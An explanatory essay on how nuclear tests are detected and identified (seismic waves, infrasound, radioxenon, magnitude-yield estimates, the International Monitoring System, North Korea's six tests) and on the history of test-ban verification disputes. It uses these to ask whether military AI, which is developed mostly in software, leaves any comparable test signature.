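# Nuclear test detection and the missing test signature of military AI

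## Test bans, verification and military AI in outline

A nuclear test is the deliberate explosion of a nuclear device, usually to find out whether a weapon design works and how powerful it is. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), states have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, and the United States carried out more than half. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive material, and instruments in other countries can detect both. These traces, which outsiders can use to identify the test, are its test signature. Because tests leave a signature, governments have been able since 1963 to agree on limits and check one another's compliance largely from a distance.

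Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for tasks ranging from steering drones to sorting intelligence reports. Its developers do most of their building and testing on computers, and computer tests produce no seismic waves. People who want international limits on AI have nonetheless looked to nuclear arms control for a precedent. Baker (2023) examined that record in detail in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and was fairly hopeful, at least about rules on AI training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. The test bans are a less encouraging precedent because they relied heavily on a signal that AI development may not produce.

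### Agreements and how states check them

Arms control covers more than disarmament. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre use the term for any agreement among states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep a technology from spreading, the New START treaty capped the number of weapons two states could hold, and other agreements restrict only what armies do in war. A test ban restricts development by removing a step on the way to new warheads, while leaving existing ones in place. The preamble of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) states that purpose when it says that ending explosions constrains the "development and qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons.

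Verification is the collection and judgement of evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. In Lamberth and Scharre's reading of the history, an agreement's legal form matters little, and states hold back mainly because they expect rivals to answer a violation in kind. Verification matters because that expectation is weak if nobody would notice the violation. But it also carries a risk, since the openness that reassures a rival may show the rival where to strike. Governments therefore look for methods that reveal compliance and not much else.

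The least intrusive of these methods is national technical means, the treaty term for a state's use of its own satellites, radars and other remote instruments to watch another state. Baker points out that the first few US–Soviet nuclear arms treaties had no other form of verification. States have accepted this kind of monitoring fairly readily and have promised not to obstruct it, for instance by jamming satellites or spreading nets over mobile missiles.

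An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a site on a state's territory. Much of the work is mundane, such as counting and measuring objects. Inspectors sometimes also take samples for a laboratory, and the hosts escort them and check their equipment. Most inspections go to sites that the host has declared. A challenge inspection can go almost anywhere, which makes it much more useful against a hidden programme but also much harder to negotiate. The usual reason for wanting a visit is that remote evidence is suggestive but not decisive. For example, a satellite image can show a new tunnel at a test site but not what the tunnel is for.

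### The three test bans

The Limited Test Ban, formally the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, so underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's border. The treaty has no article on verification, so each party relies on its own instruments.

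Eleven years later the two superpowers agreed to limit the yield of underground tests. Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Threshold Test Ban, or *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), prohibits underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Its original text provided for verification by national technical means, prohibited interference with them, and required each side to answer the other's questions. A later protocol added the right to measure the yield of any test planned above 50 kilotons, either from the shock wave at the site or from ground motion at agreed seismic stations, and to inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons.

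Neither side ratified the treaty for many years, although in 1976 each announced that it would respect the limit anyway, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The two governments agreed on the protocol's new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. A threshold is hard to verify partly because detecting an explosion does not establish a violation. Both states were openly testing below 150 kilotons, so an observer had to estimate the size of each explosion, and a moderate error could make a lawful test look like a violation.

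The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 removes the threshold and forbids its parties to carry out any nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose, in any place they control. To verify compliance, the treaty provides for the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of about 300 stations that detect waves in the ground, oceans and air, as well as radioactive particles in the air. If a recorded event looks suspicious, states can ask one another for clarification and then request an on-site inspection. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association, the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty take it to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, which leaves room for "subcritical" experiments that stop short of one.

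The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is still not in force in late 2026. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, and 188 states have signed it. Tonga became the 179th to ratify it in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), from the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO. The treaty takes effect only when all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), names nine that have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center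 for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group.

The monitoring network runs on a provisional basis, and works better than the negotiators expected, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. Meanwhile, a voluntary moratorium restrains the large nuclear powers, but it is under strain. The United States has accused Russia and China of very small tests. Both deny it, as Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. In late 2025, Washington and Moscow each threatened to resume testing. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, judged that the US government had taken no active steps to do so by September 2026, but he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

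### Three kinds of military AI

"Military AI" is a much looser category than "nuclear explosion". Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, and doubt that "no AI" could work as a clear rule the way "no gas" did. It helps to consider specific systems, chosen by how much of them an outsider could see.

An autonomous drone reveals the most to an outside observer. If it is armed and, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, it is an autonomous weapon system. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use nearly the same definition, but report that states still disagree over definitions after more than a decade of talks. A good enough camera can show such a drone's size, shape and flight, and probably its sensors, but not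 whether software or a distant pilot is choosing the target, because a weapon with autonomous software can look just like one of the same type without it.

Targeting software searches video, radar images or intercepted signals for likely targets and passes a list to officers, who may approve each entry or accept the whole list without checking it. The software has no airframe for outsiders to observe. They can observe the strikes that follow, but they can hardly tell from the damage whether a program or a human analyst first picked out the target.

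A decision aid in a command post gives even fewer outward signs. This is software that summarises incoming reports for a commander, or predicts an enemy's next move and ranks the possible replies. Staff can start using it without changing anything outside the room. In the most serious case, nuclear command and control, Lamberth and Scharre say an adversary would probably be unable to see whether limits on AI's role were being observed.

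### Models, training and updates

Modern versions of all three typically contain a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "tank". A training run is the computation that sets these values through repeated small corrections, fitting the model to data or simulated experience. Training the most capable general-purpose models is a large industrial undertaking. Lamberth and Scharre, writing when GPT-4 was the leading example, described thousands of specialised chips working for weeks. A model that only has to recognise vehicles in drone video can be far smaller.

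A simulation is software that imitates some part of the physical world. Developers can train a model on a simulated battlefield and test the finished system there, crashing a virtual drone ten thousand times without losing a real one.

Running a trained model on new inputs is called inference, and a single use takes much less computing than training did. Once a model has been trained, people can also copy it, leak it or adapt it with a little further training, without repeating the original effort. For these reasons, Lamberth and Scharre regard training as the best point at which to control access to AI through hardware.

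A software update changes a system's code, or the values inside its model, but not its hardware. Suppose an agreement allowed armed drones only if a person had to approve each attack. Inspectors might examine a drone and find the approval step in its software, but the owner could delete that step the same evening. Building an extra missile, by contrast, takes factories and months, and a satellite may detect some of the work. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option for AI until someone solves this problem, perhaps with devices that monitor the software continuously or with functions fixed permanently in the hardware.

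### Three conditions for a test ban that works

A ban on testing can hold back a weapon, and outsiders can check it from a distance, if three things are true.

1. The capability depends on a test event. A state with a new warhead design has to explode one underground before its military can rely on the weapon with full confidence.
2. Outsiders can detect the event. The underground explosion sends waves through the rock, and seismometers in other countries record them.
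3. Outsiders can identify the event as the prohibited kind. From the pattern of those waves, and from any radioactive gas that seeps out, analysts can tell the nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a mining blast.

If a weapon needs no test, states can fully comply with a test ban and still build the weapon. If it needs a test that outsiders cannot detect, a state that cheats gains an advantage over those that comply. If outsiders can detect events but not identify them, they are left with suspicions. These may be more damaging to an agreement than detecting nothing, because each ambiguous tremor gives states a reason to accuse each other or prepare tests of their own.

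Nuclear testing itself meets the conditions only in part. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025), a nuclear-armed state cannot be fully sure that a new weapon works without testing it. That is a weaker claim than saying the state could not build it. A very small explosion may also escape detection or resemble a chemical blast. It would therefore be unfair to require military AI to meet the conditions perfectly. A fairer standard is whether it comes anywhere near meeting them as well as an ordinary underground nuclear explosion of a kiloton or more does.

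Identification also depends on where negotiators draw the line between prohibited and permitted activity. The 1974 treaty covered weapon tests and left peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for excavation, to a separate agreement, so the two kinds of explosion had to be told apart. The later protocol addressed this by counting any underground nuclear explosion at a declared test site as a weapon test. The 1996 treaty banned all nuclear explosions, so an analyst who has established that an explosion was nuclear need not ask what it was for. States could accept this because hardly any had a pressing civilian use for nuclear explosions, whereas AI has widespread civilian uses. Distinguishability is the ease with which outsiders can tell a prohibited use of a technology from a permitted one. By that measure, a training run is a poor candidate for a ban of the 1996 type, since the same chips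 in the same building might be fitting a model to medical scans or to images of armoured vehicles.

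## How a nuclear explosion is detected and identified

A nuclear weapon releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, and the signals outsiders can record depend on the material around it. An explosion in the air gives off light, sound and radioactive debris, while the rock around an underground explosion traps most of the debris and turns a small part of the energy into ground motion. A review by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised in *Monitoring Nuclear Testing is Getting Easier*, divides the process into four steps: the explosion generates a signal, the signal travels, a sensor records it, and analysts work out what it was.

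### Traces in the air, under water and in space

An explosion in the open air is the easiest kind to recognise, partly because the fireball flashes twice. Its surface first glows intensely for roughly a millisecond. The shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it turns opaque and hides the hotter gas inside, so the brightness drops. As the shock front spreads and cools, the air clears and the inner fireball shines again for much longer. Lightning does not normally produce this double flash, and a satellite with a fairly simple light sensor can watch for it over a large part of the Earth. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) lists the double flash and radioactive fallout as the characteristic evidence of an atmospheric test.

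The blast also produces infrasound, sound too low for people to hear. Warm layers and winds high in the atmosphere bend these waves back towards the ground, so they can travel hundreds or thousands of kilometres. An infrasound station has several pressure sensors spread over an area, and small differences in when the waves reach each sensor give the direction of the source. Volcanoes, meteoroids and ocean swell also produce infrasound, as Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues (2019) note in *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test*, so an infrasound signal alone is only a reason to investigate further.

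Radioactive debris is better evidence. Fission splits heavy nuclei into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. In an atmospheric explosion, these products condense onto fine particles that drift with the wind. A monitoring station pumps air through a filter and measures the gamma rays from the trapped particles. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the measurement shows which isotopes the filter has caught.

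The United States detected the first Soviet test from its debris. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 22 kilotons in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. On 3 September, a US Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed filter papers to the air, and the papers came back more radioactive than usual. Further flights followed the air mass and collected more samples. Chemists found short-lived fission products in them, which meant the fission was recent, and used the mixture to date it to the last days of August. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet government had not agreed to any monitoring, and no foreign inspector had been near the site.

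Sound is the main trace of an underwater explosion. The deep ocean has a layer in which sound travels relatively slowly. Sound waves that enter this layer tend to stay in it and can cross an entire ocean with little loss. The explosion also creates a bubble of hot gas that swells and shrinks, sending out a regular series of pulses that an earthquake does not produce. Hydrophones (underwater microphones) record the sound directly. Seismometers on steep islands can also record it, because the sound shakes the ground when it strikes the coast.

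In space there is no air to form a fireball or carry a shock wave. Much of a nuclear explosion's energy leaves as X-rays, which travel freely through the vacuum, and satellites can detect the pulse. The United States launched its first pair of Vela satellites for this purpose in October 1963, a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force.

These differences largely explain which environments that treaty covered. Each government could expect to detect violations in the atmosphere, under water and in space with its own aircraft, ships and satellites. An underground explosion gives no flash and leaves most of its debris in the rock, and seismologists at the time could not reliably distinguish its ground motion from a small earthquake's. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In early 1963 they asked for seven visits a year, and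 the Soviet side offered two or three. The treaty's one condition on underground tests was the rule about debris crossing borders, and other countries could detect that debris.

### Locating an underground explosion

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. Compressional waves, or P waves, arrive first. They squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does to air. Shear waves, or S waves, arrive later and shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves follow and travel along the outermost layers of the Earth with a slower, longer motion.

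Seismologists locate the source from the arrival times. P waves travel through the top of the Earth's mantle at about 8 kilometres per second, so a station 400 kilometres away records them roughly 50 seconds after the explosion. The analyst does not know when the explosion happened, so one arrival time is not enough to locate it. With arrival times from several stations, a computer can search for the position, depth and starting time that best fit them all. Many stations are arrays of sensors, which also indicate the direction a wave came from.

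False matches are a constant problem because the ground is always shaking slightly and unrelated tremors can look like one event. The International Monitoring System's data centre in Vienna therefore requires signals from at least three of its main seismic stations before it enters an event in its official bulletin (Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov, 2021, *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*). The centre reports each location as an ellipse that probably contains the source. The size of the ellipse matters legally because the 1996 treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres.

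Analysts can locate an explosion much more precisely when the site has been used before. Two explosions in the same mountain produce nearly identical recordings at a given station, so a computer can measure tiny differences in arrival time by sliding one recording along the other until they match. Kitov and colleagues put the precision of this method at under 100 metres for the explosions at North Korea's test site. The method gives only the explosions' positions relative to each other, but analysts can use satellite images to place them on a map. Gaebler and colleagues located one North Korean test at the point where radar satellites had measured the greatest ground movement, then worked out the positions of the others from it.

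### Explosion, earthquake or mining blast

Depth can identify a seismic event as an earthquake, because earthquakes often start ten kilometres down or deeper, where no state can place a bomb. Analysts estimate depth partly from the delay between the direct P wave and an echo that first travels up and reflects off the surface. The delay grows with depth. For North Korea's 2017 explosion, Gaebler and colleagues compared recordings from four distant arrays with computed ones and found the best match at about 600 metres, though anything from 400 to 800 metres fit well. A shallow depth does not prove an explosion, since some earthquakes are shallow too.

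The direction of the first push is more informative. An explosion drives rock outward on all sides, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, compressing the ground in some directions and stretching it in others. When the same researchers reconstructed the forces at the source in 2017, uniform outward expansion made up about 60 per cent of the solution. For a smaller event about eight minutes later, about 65 per cent of the solution was inward movement. They interpreted this event as the probable collapse of the cavity the explosion had left.

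This difference at the source also affects the relative strength of the wave types. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, explain that explosions generate P waves more efficiently, while earthquakes generate relatively stronger shear waves. (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation.) At long range, seismologists compare two magnitudes. A magnitude is the logarithm of a wave's size, corrected for distance, so an increase of one unit means waves ten times larger. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures P waves with a period of about one second, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures surface waves with a period of around 20 seconds. An explosion is small and brief, so it produces these long waves weakly and its Ms is low relative to its mb. In the data centre's figures for the five North Korean tests that have both measurements,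 mb exceeds Ms by 0.9 to 1.2 units. The two values are usually closer in an ordinary earthquake of similar size.

Small events may produce no measurable surface waves, so this test can't always be used. North Korea's first explosion, in 2006, has no Ms at all. For such events, seismologists turn to nearer stations and compare P and S waves, preferably at high frequencies, where explosions produce notably weak S waves. Kitov and Rozhkov tried this on the six North Korean tests and six small aftershocks of the last two. At frequencies above 4 hertz, the two groups separated completely. At one South Korean station, the probability that any of the aftershocks belonged with the explosions was below 0.004 per cent. They warn against extending this result to natural earthquakes in the area, but other seismologists have since shown that the ratio of P to S waves also separates the six tests from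 natural earthquakes.

Small events near a test site can raise suspicion years after the last known explosion. In their 2021 paper, Kitov and colleagues searched old recordings for signals that matched known aftershocks, including signals too faint to see in the background noise. They found three matches on one day in May 2014, 467 days after North Korea's third test, and two more after its fourth. The paper's title asks whether these were aftershocks or hidden nuclear tests. The recordings closely resembled those of later aftershocks, and Kitov and colleagues attribute the largest events to cavities collapsing underground. The method can find events far smaller than those in the official bulletin, but it works best where an earlier explosion or aftershock provides a pattern to search for.

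Mining blasts were a more serious worry when negotiators were drafting the 1996 treaty. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) estimated that industry worldwide used about five million tons of explosive a year, including a few hundred blasts of more than 1,000 tons each. If every blast had shaken the ground as efficiently as a buried nuclear explosion, seismologists would have had to examine hundreds of events above magnitude 4.5 each year, and thousands of smaller ones. They actually detect about a hundredth as many. To break rock without shaking the surrounding area too much, mine operators fire rows of small charges a fraction of a second apart. The resulting signal is typically 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than that of a single well-buried charge of the same total size.

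A single large chemical charge fired all at once deep underground is very rare, but its seismic signal can be hard to tell from that of a nuclear explosion. Khalturin and colleagues found no systematic difference between the strongest signals that chemical and nuclear explosions of equal yield can produce. Seismology can therefore show that an event was an explosion without showing that it was nuclear. A state that had tested a small weapon could claim it had set off conventional explosives, and if no radioactive gas escaped, nobody could disprove the claim from the ground motion.

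### Xenon and the proof of fission

Fission produces several radioactive forms of xenon, a noble gas. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep through cracked rock and reach the air even when every solid particle from an underground explosion stays trapped. CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* describes these gases as the only radioactive evidence that a well-contained underground test would leave.

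Reactors and the plants that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so finding the gas does not prove that there was a nuclear explosion. *Discrimination of nuclear explosions against civilian sources*, an article in the journal Pure and Applied Geophysics, studies the ratios between four forms of xenon as a way to tell the sources apart. Their half-lives are about nine hours for xenon-135, two days for xenon-133m, five days for xenon-133 and twelve days for xenon-131m. Fuel stays in a power reactor for months, so the longer-lived forms have time to build up. An explosion makes its fission products in an instant, so a fresh sample from one contains a much higher proportion of the short-lived forms. The ratios change at known rates as the gas ages, so analysts can also estimate when the fission took place.

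This evidence fades quickly. About a sixth of the original xenon-133 remains after two weeks, and less than a thousandth after 55 days, by which time the xenon-135 is gone. The wind also has to carry the gas to a station. When a station records unusual xenon, meteorologists run models of past winds backwards to see where the air came from. A match with the place and time of a suspicious tremor links the xenon to the tremor, although the case may be weaker if the air also passed over a reactor.

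### From magnitude to yield

Once analysts have identified an explosion, they can estimate its yield from its body-wave magnitude. The usual relation is

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists obtain from explosions of known yield. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b sets how fast the magnitude grows with yield. For hard rock at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Khalturin and colleagues cite published values of a = 4.45 and b = 0.75.

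For a one-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45. For 150 kilotons, the limit in the 1974 treaty, the logarithm is about 2.18:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 ≈ 6.08

The result agrees well with experience. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for the largest Soviet explosions under that treaty.

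A 150-fold increase in yield thus adds only 1.6 units of magnitude. A weapon therefore has to be very small before its signal disappears, but small errors in magnitude cause large errors in estimated yield. Solving for yield gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b), and overestimating the magnitude by 0.1 raises the estimated yield by about 36 per cent. An analyst who made that error with a lawful 150-kiloton test would estimate its yield at about 200 kilotons and report a violation.

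The constants also vary with the rock. For the Nevada Test Site the published values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81, so a one-kiloton explosion there produces a magnitude about half a unit lower than at Semipalatinsk. This difference made the 1974 limit harder to verify. At a new site, nobody knows the right constants. North Korea's 2006 test had a magnitude of 4.08, which corresponds to 0.3 kilotons with the Semipalatinsk values and 1.6 kilotons with the Nevada ones.

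Yield estimates for the 2017 test vary similarly. Gaebler and colleagues measured a magnitude of 6.2 and estimated around 400 kilotons, using constants from the Soviet Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. They cautioned that this might be too high, partly because the mountain's shape probably strengthened the waves and added about 0.1 to the magnitude. Other researchers have estimated about 250 kilotons. The data centre's magnitude of 6.07, combined with the Semipalatinsk constants, would give about 145 kilotons. The explosion was clearly far larger than any earlier North Korean test, but its yield remains uncertain by a factor of two or more.

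### The International Monitoring System

The network that the 1996 treaty set up combines four of these methods. When complete, it will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the stations were certified at the end of 2025, meaning they met the technical requirements and were in operation.

| Station type | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | What it records |
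|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Ground motion, sent continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | Ground motion, sent on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles in the air |

Forty of the radionuclide stations are also due to have equipment for detecting noble gases. By the end of 2025, 32 had it, and 26 of those systems were certified. The laboratories, 14 of which are certified, analyse samples that need closer study. Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover all the oceans because sound travels so far in water. Six use hydrophones and five are seismic stations on islands. CTBTO reported in *HA08 North repaired* that the network achieved full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time in 2026, after repairs to part of an Indian Ocean station.

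The remaining stations tend to be in politically or physically difficult places. One of the latest is an infrasound station on the Antarctic Peninsula, certified on 5 October 2026. In *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, the University of Alaska Fairbanks describes how its engineers crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat and built the station in 20 days. The station must be online at least 98 per cent of the time, and it runs on solar panels and batteries because fuel is hard to deliver.

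The monitoring system is fairly cheap to run by military standards. CTBTO's approved budget was about $139 million for each of 2025 and 2026, counting a euro as equal to a dollar. That covers the whole organisation, including offices, training courses and preparations for inspections, but not the original cost of building the network. Ageing equipment is a growing expense, and CTBTO warns that it cannot keep running stations past their useful life.

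A detection threshold is the smallest event that a monitoring system can reliably record. The CTBTO puts the network's threshold at about 500 tons. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, place its seismic threshold well below one kiloton worldwide, at 90 per cent confidence. Their figure applies to explosions packed tightly in rock, not to decoupled ones, where a large cavity muffles the signal. With the Semipalatinsk constants, 500 tons corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2. Many parts of the world have stations close enough to record events much smaller than the worldwide threshold.

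The network only detects and locates events. The CTBTO sends its data and bulletins to the member states, which decide under the treaty whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Some states have much more evidence than the shared data. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) notes that American national technical means, whose capabilities are mostly classified, also identify explosions and attribute them to a particular state. The satellites that detect the double flash and the X-ray pulse belong to these national systems, as the international network has no satellites. A small state without its own intelligence service can still examine the seismic and radionuclide data, so it depends less on what a large state tells it.

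### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only state known to have tested nuclear weapons this century. It carried out all six tests underground at Punggye-ri, a mountainous site in the northeast. The magnitudes and location areas below are the data centre's figures, from Kitov and colleagues.

| Date | Body-wave magnitude | Area of location ellipse (km²) | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
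| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | 880 | Xenon-133 in Canada, two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 265 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 180 | Japan and Russia, about 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.81 | 193 | None confirmed |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.09 | 153 | None confirmed |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 109 | Disputed |

North Korea's first test, in 2006, came when the network was only about 60 per cent operational. The CTBTO says 22 stations detected it, compared with 61 for the 2009 test and 96 for the 2013 test. More stations were working by the time of the later tests, and those explosions were larger. Only ten of the planned 40 noble gas systems were running in 2006, but one at Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres from the test site, recorded raised levels of xenon-133 two weeks after the explosion. Wind models showed that the gas could have come from North Korea.

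When North Korea tested a nuclear device in September 2017, CTBTO's computers detected the explosion automatically from 36 seismic stations, and member states had the first automatic analysis about an hour later. Within two days, analysts had issued a reviewed location based on 131 seismic stations (CTBTO, *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*, 2017). The mountain's surface moved so violently that it pushed the air above it, and an infrasound station in Russia, 401 kilometres away, recorded the resulting pressure wave about 24 minutes after the explosion.

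The radioactive evidence is much patchier. No station found any xenon after the 2009 test. After the 2013 test, detection took almost two months, possibly because the gas escaped only when the cavity collapsed or workers reopened a tunnel. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* treats the xenon from that test as confirmation of fission. Accounts of the 2017 test differ. CTBTO stated in April 2018 that it had detected no radioactivity from the explosion or its aftershocks. Gaebler and colleagues agreed that the xenon recorded in the region in September 2017 probably didn't come from the test site, but thought that a detection in Russia in October might indicate a delayed leak. Both accounts may be right if CTBTO counted only detections it could firmly attribute to the test.

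The CTBTO's standard is that an explosion counts as nuclear only after someone has detected its radioactivity. At most three of North Korea's six tests have met it, but almost nobody doubts that the others were nuclear. The seismic evidence shows large explosions at a known test site, and no plausible mining operation would set off thousands of tons of explosive at once inside that mountain. North Korea also announced every test, and in 2006 it did so six days in advance.

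That makes the monitoring network's record easier to achieve than it first appears. Baker found no known major failure by the network, but an undetected test would not appear in such a count, and North Korea wanted the world to know about its bombs. A state trying to hide a test would choose a smaller yield, and probably a site without a history of explosions. The National Academy of Sciences pointed out in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) that such a state would also have to keep every signal low enough to escape detection at the same time. A deeper shaft, for instance, may hold in the gas, but the explosion will still shake the ground.

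## The limits of nuclear test detection and who decides what is enough

In the summer of 1958, before governments had agreed on any test ban, scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to study whether a monitoring system could detect violations. They concluded that it could, according to *Nuclear Test Bans*, a 1985 National Academies history of the negotiations. They proposed a system with 160 to 170 staffed land stations, ten ships and a right of on-site inspection, and expected it to detect and identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. Based on their report, President Eisenhower called for treaty talks, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in October.

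### Three inspections or seven

The technical agreement did not last long. American delegates first reported that, judging by recent underground tests, the smallest explosion seismologists could tell from an earthquake was about twice as large as the experts had assumed. They then raised the possibility that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would register at distant stations as a far smaller explosion. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and shakes the surrounding rock, but in a large enough cavity the pressure on the walls stays low and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. American calculations suggested that this effect, called decoupling, could shrink the signal by a factor of 100 or more.

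Soviet delegates dismissed the new findings as an attempt to prevent an agreement, while opponents of a ban in Washington treated them as proof that nobody could verify one. Rodgers and Bermudez recount in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the United States later exploded a nuclear device called Sterling in a Mississippi salt dome to study decoupling. Decoupling turned out to be real, but no experiment on record has matched the calculated factor of 100.

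In 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground explosions above magnitude 4.75, so that negotiators would not have to agree on how yield translates into ground motion. But this limit would have allowed larger explosions in some places than in others. By today's published constants, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 2.5 kilotons at Semipalatinsk and 11 in Nevada. The two sides came fairly close to a deal along these lines, but the talks stalled after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May.

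The number of inspections then came to symbolize the remaining disputes. The American proposal of 1960 implied about 20 a year. The Kennedy administration asked for 12 to 20 in 1961 and seven by early 1963, while Khrushchev never agreed to more than three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that getting his colleagues to accept three had used up his political credit.

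Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes each figure as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from seismology. The earthquake counts support his view. The National Academies estimated that the Soviet Union had around 100 earthquakes a year above magnitude 3.8, excluding those too deep or too far out at sea to be tests. If seismology could not distinguish most of these from tests, either three or seven visits would have covered only a small sample.

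A comprehensive ban failed over more than a difference of four inspections. The sides also disagreed about how many automatic seismic stations each country should host (three versus eight to ten) and what inspectors could do. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of three inspections, saying that the West would use them for spying. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the Limited Test Ban in ten days by excluding underground tests.

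### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban of 1974 moved the argument from whether an explosion was nuclear to how large it was. The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with what seismologists could measure. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, word came from Washington that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing below 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these three limits.

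American analysts had derived their magnitude–yield formula from explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs part of a P wave. The rock under Kazakhstan is cooler, so an explosion there sends out a stronger signal for the same yield. The Nevada formula had already overestimated the yield of a 1965 American test in Alaska, giving 300 kilotons instead of 80. With the published constants for the two sites, it gives roughly 460 kilotons for a lawful 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk.

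In 1976 the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above the limit. The next year, its scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. This raised the risk of false accusations, since a 150-kiloton explosion would still look like one of about 260 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

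Officials also misdescribed the random error. American yield estimates had a factor-of-two uncertainty, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a government planning to cheat cannot control whether the error makes its test look smaller or larger. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and the same chance of registering above 600.

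Both men favoured a complete test ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that campaigned for one. Their technical case is still strong. With the best estimate of the geological correction, the estimated yields of a few Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons, but all were within the scatter expected from lawful tests. The two men also cite a series of reviews that found no technical basis for the charge.

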